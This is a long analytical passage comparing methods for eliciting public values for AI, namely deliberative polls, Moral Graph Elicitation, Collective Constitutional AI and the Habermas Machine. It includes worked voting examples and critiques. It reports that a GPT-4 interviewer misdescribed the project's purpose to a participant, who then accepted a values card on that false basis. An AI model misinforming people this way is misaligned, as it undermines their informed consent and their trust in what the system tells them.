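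A considered opinion that fades wasn't necessarily worse than the one that replaced it. It may have faded because participants went home to the same news and friends. But if someone no longer holds a view a year later, it is harder to call it what they really think. A developer who trained an AI on that view would be following people's judgment at one moment over the judgment they live by.

Participants in all four countries rated the chatbot forum at about 8 out of 10 or higher, which shows they found it worthwhile but not whether their views improved. In Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists, the converted reader also says the book opened her eyes.

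The polls support the claim that people form the opinions they give in the second survey after learning more and hearing objections. Nobody has shown that these opinions are closer to a correct answer, and for a question like how chatbots should discuss abortion, there may be no agreed answer to check them against.

### Who speaks, and who writes the briefing

A confident speaker could dominate a small group even when the briefing is balanced. In Dallas, moderators were there to prevent this. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Online, the Stanford software limits each turn to 45 seconds, keeps a visible queue, and prompts people who haven't spoken. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study that found speaking turns on this platform were as evenly shared as in face-to-face events.

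Those rules give everyone the chance to speak, but more than a quarter of participants typically stayed silent on a given proposal, and these silent participants tended to move towards what the others said. So people who like speaking probably have more influence. A participant's final opinion may also depend partly on which group they landed in. Across a hundred groups, much of that variation averages out, so the poll's overall result is more reliable than any one person's change of mind.

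The organizers' power over the agenda is harder to average out because it affects every group at once. Meta chose the four countries, and participants rated proposals already on the agenda. An advisory committee can check that the briefing presents the arguments on each of the 38 proposals fairly, but participants still won't rate a proposal that nobody thought to include.

The Dallas results give some reassurance that the briefing wasn't slanted towards one party. Participants became more sympathetic to immigrants, usually a left-wing position, but less keen on a higher minimum wage and bonds for newborns, which were Democratic proposals. A briefing that consistently favoured one party would probably not have produced both shifts, though this one could still have been slanted on particular topics. A direct test would give separate groups briefings written by rival committees and compare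 the results. The groups in these polls worked from a common agenda, so their results can't show how much difference another briefing would have made.

Most of the evidence also comes from people close to the method. *Can We Deliberate Please*, a Democracy Journal article by a writer who watched one of the online polls, calls the practice "more or less owned and operated" by Fishkin. He co-wrote the main paper on the Dallas poll and the report on Meta's chatbot forum. Several of the researchers behind the 2026 reanalysis are at Stanford, where two of them helped develop the online platform. These researchers have reported rising disagreement and small effects, which counts in their favour, but independent replications would be stronger evidence.

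Like a simulation, a deliberative poll about the abortion case would involve choosing which testimony to present. In a poll, a committee makes that choice before the event, critics can read the briefing, and participants who think something is missing can raise it with their group or ask the experts about it.

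## Can a crowd judge which values are wiser?

A deliberative poll records what people think after they have learned more, but it doesn't ask them whether the new opinion is better than the old one. In Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), the method Klingefjord and colleagues use to build the moral graph, participants make that comparison by judging whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser. Each arrow in the graph points from the less wise value to the wiser one.

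### From a slogan to a values card

Participants first pick one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One comes from the Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer instead of doing homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

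People often reply with a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot may then ask what good thing the rule protects, or what the person paid attention to at a time when they lived by it. If they can't think of such a time, it may ask what someone they admire would notice in the same position.

These questions follow from the method's definition of values, which comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are the criteria people use in choosing that are more than a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants a place that is open and where the two of them can talk closely. Only the wish for closeness counts as a value, because wanting the restaurant to be open doesn't reflect what this person cherishes.

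A values card lists several criteria that a person uses together, under a title and a short summary. The list matters more than the title, because people mean different things by the same word. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. One person attends to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to wordings that the listener might misread, and another to a bodily sense of whether they really endorse what they are saying.

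Participants can ask for changes to their card until they are satisfied, and 97% of those in the trial ended up with one. The software first searches the existing cards, and a language model checks whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card instead of a new one and says how well it fits. The 500 participants produced only 85 distinct values, and 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well, although the first person with that value had settled its wording.

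One published transcript shows how much the chatbot can contribute. A woman says that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asks about her own life, she recalls thinking she was pregnant in college and says she would have had an abortion. She says she was scared and thought mostly of herself. The chatbot drafts a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objects that she cannot encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considers a false religion.

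The chatbot replied that the card was about ChatGPT's conversations with her, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". That reply misdescribed the project. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, describes the aim as one model that Republicans, Democrats and people around the world could all consider wise. Her card went into the shared graph, and the published version lacks her condition. She was free to reject the text, but she accepted it after the chatbot had misinformed her about its purpose.

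### What "wiser" means

Value A is wiser than value B for a person in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. The definition gives two ways this could happen.

One value may be wiser than another because it clarifies what was important about the other all along. This idea comes from Taylor, who used the term "epistemic gain" for a step that corrects an error or omission in an earlier view. On his account, people can recognize such a step as progress without agreeing on an ultimate principle, such as always maximizing pleasure.

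Alternatively, A may balance B against something else that matters. This idea comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who writes about values that are more comprehensive than the ones they replace. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of honesty and tact, which often conflict. Respect for the listener includes both, and it can explain when one should give way to the other.

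Many changes of mind don't fit the definition. In the parenting case, participants agreed that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity produces it more effectively. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, and someone who switched between those two would have decided that a different good mattered more.

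This gives the crowd an explicit standard for telling a gain from a mere change, which deliberative polls lack. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, it starts from people's own sense of what is wiser, but real people judge each step, whereas his AI would predict the whole sequence. The weakness is that the definition concerns a person who has learned to live by the wiser value, while most voters haven't and are judging the change from a description.

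### From a story to an arrow

GPT-4 writes the description. It first groups cards that might be less wise and wiser versions of the same concern. For a pair within a group, it states what both values are about, what someone moving from one to the other would come to understand, and then how each item on the old card would change. It uses these notes to write a short first-person story.

In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to push through routines and follow role models, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator starts reading about it for hours without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way.

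Each participant reads three stories, which the software picks to be close to the participant's own concerns, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each story became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gains an arrow. The arrow holds only in a particular context, a short phrase such as "When advising someone in distress", which a language model also writes. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule, in which the team also discards a pair if a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way or if the answers vary widely.

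Each arrow is based on few people's judgments. The 500 participants read three stories each, so they gave at most 1,500 judgments. Even if every judgment had gone to a pair that ended up with an arrow, the trial's 100 arrows would have averaged 15 judgments each, and a majority of 15 is eight people.

### Finding the leading value

To find the wisest value, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, because it considers where the arrows pointing to each value come from as well as how many there are. They compare it to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then asking those people the same question and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

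PageRank can be pictured as a reader moving through the graph. At each step, the reader follows an outgoing arrow with a probability called the damping factor, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a value at random. If a value has no outgoing arrows, the reader always jumps at random. A value's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

Suppose a graph has five values. B1, B2 and B3 each point to A, and A points to D. Random jumps bring every value the same share of visits, which we can call b. The three B values receive nothing else. A also receives 85% of the score of each B, and D receives 85% of the score of A:

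A = b + 0.85 × 3b = 3.55b

D = b + 0.85 × 3.55b ≈ 4.02b

The five scores add up to 1, so 3b + 3.55b + 4.02b = 1, and b is about 0.095.

| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B1, B2 and B3 | 0 | 0.095 each |
| A | 3 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.38 |

D ranks first with a single arrow because it inherits most of A's support. This makes sense if judgments of wisdom carry over from one step to the next, so that if A is wiser than B1 and D is wiser than A, D is also wiser than B1. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seemed to hold for at least one step in the trial, but that the assumption needs more research.

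The ranking also depends on the damping factor, which has no moral meaning. With the same five values and a damping factor below two-thirds, A would come first. A would also come first with a damping factor of 0.85 if seven values pointed to it instead of three. D's lead comes from the one arrow from A to D, so the few people who voted for that arrow decide the winner, however many voted for the other three.

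### What the trial found

The team recruited 500 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, through the research platform Prolific. They took a median of 15 minutes. The graph they produced contains many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different values both judged some other value wiser than their own.

Participants agreed most clearly about how to advise someone facing a choice. They thought it wiser to help a confused person work through the confusion than to tell them to follow their intuition. In this graph, at least, they also thought that helping a person find mentors was better than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about those viewpoints was better still.

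Some of this agreement comes from changing the question. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that people agree much more when the question is "slightly more abstract", about what a model should take into account instead of what it should say. Republicans and Democrats in the trial agreed on how to advise the girl while still disagreeing about abortion. The main consideration for the woman in the transcript was whether abortion kills a child, and her final card doesn't mention it.

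The best-known figure from the trial is that 89% thought the outcome fair. The team got this figure by showing participants their own value beside two neighbours in the finished graph, one that other people had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and asking whether their value was placed fairly.

The same paper describes the 89% figure differently elsewhere. The abstract gives it as the share who thought the whole graph was fair, and an appendix gives it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Answers to the question about neighbours support neither of these stronger claims. A participant may think her value has a fair place on the graph and still prefer it to the one above.

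The team also tested whether values would carry over to situations other than the ones people had described them in. Participants saw six cards, some from the question they had picked and some from the other two, and chose the ones they thought it wise to apply to their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two.

The almost identical rates are weaker evidence that values transfer than they seem, because the software had filtered the six cards. It drew on the most popular and the newest cards and kept those closest in meaning to the participant's own value, so a card from the weapons question reached someone answering the girl only if it already resembled what that person cared about. The test shows that similar values looked equally fitting to participants whichever question they came from, but not that values gathered on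 three questions can guide an AI on a fourth.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph brings out expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. For the abortion question, they treated having had or considered an abortion as relevant experience. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned this, and these participants had described 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As votes accumulated, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking, but it slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

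That is what the method is supposed to do, but this is one value on one question, and nearly four in five of those conversations produced a different value. The woman in the transcript would probably count as experienced, since she had thought she was pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. Her card still ranked below another called "Faith-anchored personal growth". We would also need to know how often "Informed Autonomy" came up among people without that experience before crediting experience with its rise.

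### Voting on statements instead

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, and had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant entries, which cut 1,127 submissions to 275.

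Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that a statement represents a group when its members are much more likely than other people to vote a certain way on it. For a constitution, Huang and colleagues wanted statements that every group liked, so they multiplied the estimated shares of agreement in each group:

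Score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

In a hypothetical example, one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 78% support overall and a score of 0.45. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49. The formula gives a small group some protection against a large one.

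This process required well over majority agreement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes it as a kind of majority rule. The lowest score that got into the constitution was 0.723, so every statement had at least about 72% agreement in each of the two groups. The researchers chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic was already using.

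The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the public model explained why scientists consider it real.

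The experiment left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. But the experiment did produce a working model that other people can compare with another model.

A vote on Polis measures how many people agree with a statement when they come across it. Voters don't have to give reasons, and most see only some of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports that in a Taiwanese consultation on ridesharing, the average participant voted on about 5% of 197 statements. In the constitution experiment, each person judged roughly one in seven of the statements that passed moderation.

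Discussion can change these votes. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a field study with vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, in which participants discussed the five statements that had divided Polis voters most. Their opinions shifted and came closer together, though how much varied by statement. A Polis vote is therefore closer to an initial survey than to a considered judgment.

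A vote in MGE records whether a person thinks a particular change from one value to another was a gain. Voters have at least spent some time describing a value of their own and have read a story that gives a reason for the change. But the story gives only reasons in favour, while the briefing for a deliberative poll sets out the arguments on both sides. If a considered judgment requires weighing opposing reasons, the arrows in the moral graph don't represent considered judgments either.

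To compare how people felt about the two methods, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis consultations with 300 Americans each. One repeated the request for chatbot rules, and the other asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl. MGE participants gave higher ratings on every relevant question, such as whether they trusted the process. However, the inventors of MGE ran both sides of this comparison, and people may well enjoy a chatbot that asks about their lives more than voting on a page of statements.

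### How much GPT-4 decided

The more serious doubt is whether the graph's arrows reflect the participants' judgment or GPT-4's. The model chose which values to compare, proposed the direction of each arrow, and wrote the argument for it. Participants could vote down its proposals but couldn't propose arrows of their own.

One could easily write a story in the opposite direction. A curious woman starts a dozen hobbies and finishes none. One winter she makes herself practise the piano every day, and by spring she can play the pieces she loves. She concludes that discipline made her curiosity more fruitful. Readers who saw only this story might have voted for an arrow from curiosity to discipline.

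Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to the model's biases, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real changes of mind that participants describe in their interviews. A simpler test would be to give half the voters the reversed story. Comparing the two groups' votes would show whether each arrow reflects the participants' judgment or the story.

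The interview may also affect the values it records. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's value priorities before and after they discussed a personal dilemma with a language model, while a comparison group read a fixed response instead. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. The study didn't examine MGE, but a similar shift would matter there, because participants describe their values to a chatbot and judge the stories soon afterwards. It would also favour values that did well in the trial, such as autonomy and personal conscience.

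The published trial used GPT-4, so it is unknown whether the result meets the condition that a different AI would not change it. Repeating the whole process with another company's model would show how much the result depends on the choice of AI.

### Cycles, culture and context

Sometimes a graph has no wisest value. If majorities think B is wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, the arrows form a circle, much like the preferences of the person in Arbital's example who has circular preferences about pizza toppings. In a circle of three values with no other arrows, PageRank gives all three the same score. Klingefjord and colleagues expect circles on questions that are really about who gains power at whose expense, and they say their process can't resolve these circles. They suggest building separate models for different groups or holding an ordinary vote.

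The trial produced one small cycle, and the team left its arrows out of the ranking. Many people would predict more cycles for a topic like abortion, but the process had few chances to find them. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph has arrows between fewer than 3% of them. Many pairs concern unrelated subjects, and GPT-4 wrote stories only for pairs that it could present as progress. The pairs most likely to create a cycle are probably those that are hard to describe as progress in one direction.

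All the participants were American. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The method's definition of a value could also cause problems abroad, because it is based on what an individual attends to and considers part of living well. Someone who defers to a religious authority out of duty may be repeatedly asked for a more personal reason in the interview.

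The method also records how people think a human should respond, although a language model will use the answers. Klingefjord and colleagues mention therapy, where an AI's ideal role may differ from a human therapist's. Similarly, it may be right for an aunt who has known the girl all her life to tell her what to do, but not for a chatbot that knows two sentences about her.

### The model that the graph was meant to train

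In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to follow the trial with a graph covering 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world, and then to train a version of ChatGPT on it. The team also sought money on the funding site Manifund for a four-to-six-month project to produce a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper. It hoped that a more capable AI might one day add its own arrows for people to check.

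In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks which parts of an answer express which value. No paper accompanies it. Its training data came from a series of prompts that had a language model work out what to attend to in a user's situation and then write a suitable answer. The Institute's project list described the work as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". The model kept the format of the values card, but an AI decided what deserved attention instead of a crowd, which brings WiseLLama closer to simulated idealization than to what the 500 Americans did.

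In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still cited the 500-person trial as their main example of the approach. They described structured representations of values, a family that includes the moral graph, as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They listed as an open question whether MGE can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. The Institute had also taken up economics, with a June 2025 post about "market intermediaries", AI agents that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much they benefit their customers.

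Nobody appears to have published a model trained on a moral graph that real people made. The closest work is a demonstration in the original paper, where one of the researchers played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. Before each reply, a GPT-4 system looked up the values in the graph that matched the situation. The replies clearly drew on those values, so the graph can steer a model's answers, but one conversation written by a researcher provides little evidence about whether the answers were wise.

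This also limits what we can conclude from the participants' approval. They liked the process, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. But they were rating an interview and a diagram, and had never used a model that followed the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

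## What happens when an AI mediates between the participants?

An AI mediator drafts a text for a group to agree on, whereas Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't require participants to agree on a text. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

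The machine copies a technique called caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each side privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Tessler and colleagues credit with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

### From five opinions to one statement

A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round lasts about 15 minutes:

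1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model turns the opinions into 16 draft statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, so the group receives several drafts.
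5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and rate how strongly they agree with each. The same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winning statement. The machine drafts and selects again, this time using the criticisms as well, and the participants rank the revised versions.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

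Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The drafting model was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model was trained on those participants' rankings.

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs by counting how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats every other statement wins the election. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win. It also handles near-copies well, whereas if everyone had a single vote, three versions of a popular idea could split its supporters and all lose. This matters here because a language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably repeat itself.

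### A wrong guess about one person

Suppose the question is how an AI should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and the machine has three drafts. In P, the AI encourages her to decide for herself. In Q, it helps her think the decision through and suggests people she could talk to. In R, it sends her to an older and wiser member of her church. Five invented participants would rank the drafts like this:

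| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | P | Q | R |
| Carl and Dee | R | Q | P |
| Eve | Q | P | R |

Q wins because it beats both other statements by 3 to 2. Carl, Dee and Eve prefer it to P, and Ann, Ben and Eve prefer it to R. If each person had voted only for their favourite, Q would have come last, because only Eve puts it first. Choosing this voting rule therefore already favours a statement that most people find acceptable over one that a few people strongly prefer.

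Now suppose the predicting model is right that Dee puts R first but wrong that she ranks P above Q. Ann, Ben and Dee now seem to prefer P to Q, so P beats Q by 3 to 2. P also beats R by 3 to 2, so the machine picks P.

This mistake would be easy to make because Dee's 65 words about why the girl should turn to her church make her first choice clear but may not show which of the other answers she dislikes less.

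The outcome depends on which drafts the group sees. If another run of the machine has produced Q, the participants see both drafts, Dee ranks Q above P, and the real vote corrects the error. If the group sees only P and R, or several versions of P, P wins the real vote too, and nobody knows that Q was an option. So the participants' votes can correct how the AI ranks the drafts they see, but the AI decides which drafts to show them.

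When the group criticizes P, Carl, Dee and Eve could still object that it doesn't mention people the girl could talk to, and the revised drafts might then resemble Q. But they would have to think of that objection themselves. The model that misjudged Dee would also choose which revisions she sees, although by then it would have her criticism to use.

In a January 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that when the team tested the parts of the machine separately, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. This election is the same prediction step that could hide Q.

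They propose showing people the predicted rankings during the discussion and letting them correct any mistakes. If Dee saw "R, P, Q" next to her name, she could swap the last two, and Q would win. Checking everything would be tedious, because 16 drafts of the usual length come to about 2,000 words. People who had read and ranked them all would also no longer need a prediction. It would be more practical to ask only about close contests. Here, asking Dee to choose between P and Q would be enough.

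Letting participants correct the rankings would also help with fairness. Tessler and colleagues compare a model that misreads some people more often than others to an election with a confusing ballot. They expect this to affect people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, who would also gain most from being able to correct the rankings. They suggest exploring the idea but report no trial of it.

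Correcting the rankings doesn't help if the first model never wrote the draft that should win. The 2024 machine did nothing to make its drafts diverse except check that they weren't identical. The 2026 paper recommends a set of drafts that reflects the spread of opinion in the group, with some leaning further towards one side than others.

### How it compared with human mediators

The team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

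The machine's lead over the amateur human mediators was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. After the team adjusted for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the groups with human mediators did not write criticisms.

A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. In their summary, Tessler and colleagues also list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. But the ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The raters did think the human mediators' statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion, which may be what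 the summary means by fairness.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three main cohorts totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Another experiment, with 245 new participants, tested whether people simply favour whatever they have worked on longer. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants ranked these statements below the ones that used their criticisms.

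### Whether groups became less divided

The team measured division by asking people, before and after the session, whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". A group's agreement score is the difference between the percentages on each side. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points (60% minus 40%), and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60.

Scores rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

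Another 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their agreement scores did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views without a mediator, but these participants couldn't reply to anyone. The experiment shows that just reading other people's opinions didn't bring groups together. It doesn't compare the machine with a conversation like those in a deliberative poll.

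The convergence may not be due entirely to the AI. Groups' views converged in a similar way when they preferred the human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause, whether the mediator is a person or an AI.

### What happened to minority views

People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A mediator could cause this by writing statements that favour the larger side, so the team checked the statements.

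Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, almost exactly their share. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. They infer that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the machine adjusts the text.

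This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. An opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. The line also shows only which way a text leans, not whether the text answers anyone's reasons. If Carl objects that the girl owes obedience to God, a revision that suggests she talk to her pastor will move towards his side without mentioning his reason.

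### A representative sample, and the missing replications

Most participants came from an online platform where people do paid tasks. To test the machine on a more typical group, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies by lottery. In April and May 2023, a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. Only this group was representative, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the whole study's sample that way.

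Agreement within groups rose as it had before. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the team could also see whether groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
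| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis and describe no control group for the assembly, so deliberation may not account for all of the change.

They also checked whether a slant in the model had caused the shifts. Groups whose statements leaned towards a position were not significantly more likely to move towards it. But this check compares groups with one another, so it could easily miss a slant that affected all of them equally, such as the model making every group's statement on prisons a little more lenient.

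The team registered its main analyses in advance and found similar results in three cohorts, including on topics it had kept out of the training data. All this evidence comes from the laboratory that built the machine, and no independent group appears to have published a rerun. The closest thing to outside evidence in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* is a survey that asked 1,850 Germans how useful AI would be for six tasks in deliberation. Respondents saw nothing an AI had written, so the survey measures attitudes to AI mediation, not how well it works.

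### Whether agreement is the right aim

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe holds that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, but required participants to be open to agreement. Without that openness, people are only trying to win, but they can have it, argue honestly and still disagree.

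*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a Süddeutsche Zeitung article, reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" is broader than consensus. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives a later vote or negotiation a clearer starting point. They also want the machine's statements to be proposals that people can reject, not binding decisions.

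This answers part of the objection, since a statement that maps a disagreement accurately could be very useful. But the drafting model learned from statements that people rated highly, and the simulated election picks the draft the group is predicted to prefer. This process may well favour a vague sentence that everyone can sign over a precise account of why the group is split. The team itself worries that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

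### The political choices in the design

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine has a theory of democracy built in, although its designers treat their choices as neutral. They judge it by speed, fairness and how many people it can handle, and each criterion reflects a view of what deliberation is for. He thinks people should work out what they want by arguing with one another, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

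Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers and their model determined what people could discuss. The team wrote 175 sample questions, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. He concedes that the machine doesn't require this, because participants could bring their own questions.

Some of his criticism applies better to an earlier version of the machine. He calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian because a 2022 predecessor chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 machine uses rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up strengths of preference assumes that those strengths can be compared between people, and that it rewards exaggeration. They also point out that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. This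 supports his broader point, since someone has to decide how much weight a minority deserves, and in these trials the designers did.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a related concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's summary (2025), they suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, and so saw it as more objective than it was. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they could know this without knowing that a model had guessed their votes or that it might have filtered out a draft they would have preferred.

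### Deliberating without meeting

The participants never address one another. They write to the AI and read the statements it sends back, so they see other people's reasons only if a statement includes them. Palomo Hernández notes that they take part at just four points, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and that nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the website of the computing magazine CACM, likewise argues that AI should support the "human and relational elements" of democratic participation.

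Private participation keeps confident speakers from dominating, and people may be more honest when nobody in the group can disapprove of them. In the team's surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had affected the outcome.

The drawback is easiest to see when people disagree about facts or experience. If Ben writes that abortion usually causes lasting depression, Eve can't ask him where he read it. She may never see the claim, or she may see it in a group statement without knowing who made it. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The 200 people in the assembly also had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage. The results are therefore some way short of considered judgments.

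Tessler and colleagues accept that their format loses some of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people build in person. They leave open whether a good proposal needs these, or whether people will keep to an agreement without them. They also suggest giving the AI a smaller role. A human facilitator could edit its drafts, or it could help people learn about the topic before the group's discussion begins, though that would risk manipulation.

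### What an agreed statement shows about values

Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" as linguists do, to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it.

The 2024 surveys suggest that this distinction matters in practice. After each round, participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of cases and movement towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their view. Since at most 39.7% of cases involved a reported change, people must have preferred the group's statement while saying their view hadn't changed in at least 26.9% of cases.

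Some participants may have found that the AI expressed their view better than they had in five minutes, while others may only have found its text acceptable. The survey can't distinguish between these reactions, and only the first shows a developer what someone values.

Suppose all five people accept a statement that the AI should take the girl's fear seriously, help her think, and suggest someone she trusts. Carl accepts it because he expects that person to be her pastor, and Ann because it leaves the decision to the girl. If the girl then asks the AI for the address of a clinic, the statement doesn't cover her request, and Carl's and Ann's reasons for accepting the statement support opposite answers. A values card would at least give a developer something to apply to a new case.

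Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants the statement for. It can work much like a treaty if the goal is the kind of negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. It is much weaker as evidence of what people would value after reflection, and the confidential ratings before and after each session are better evidence of whether anyone changed their position.

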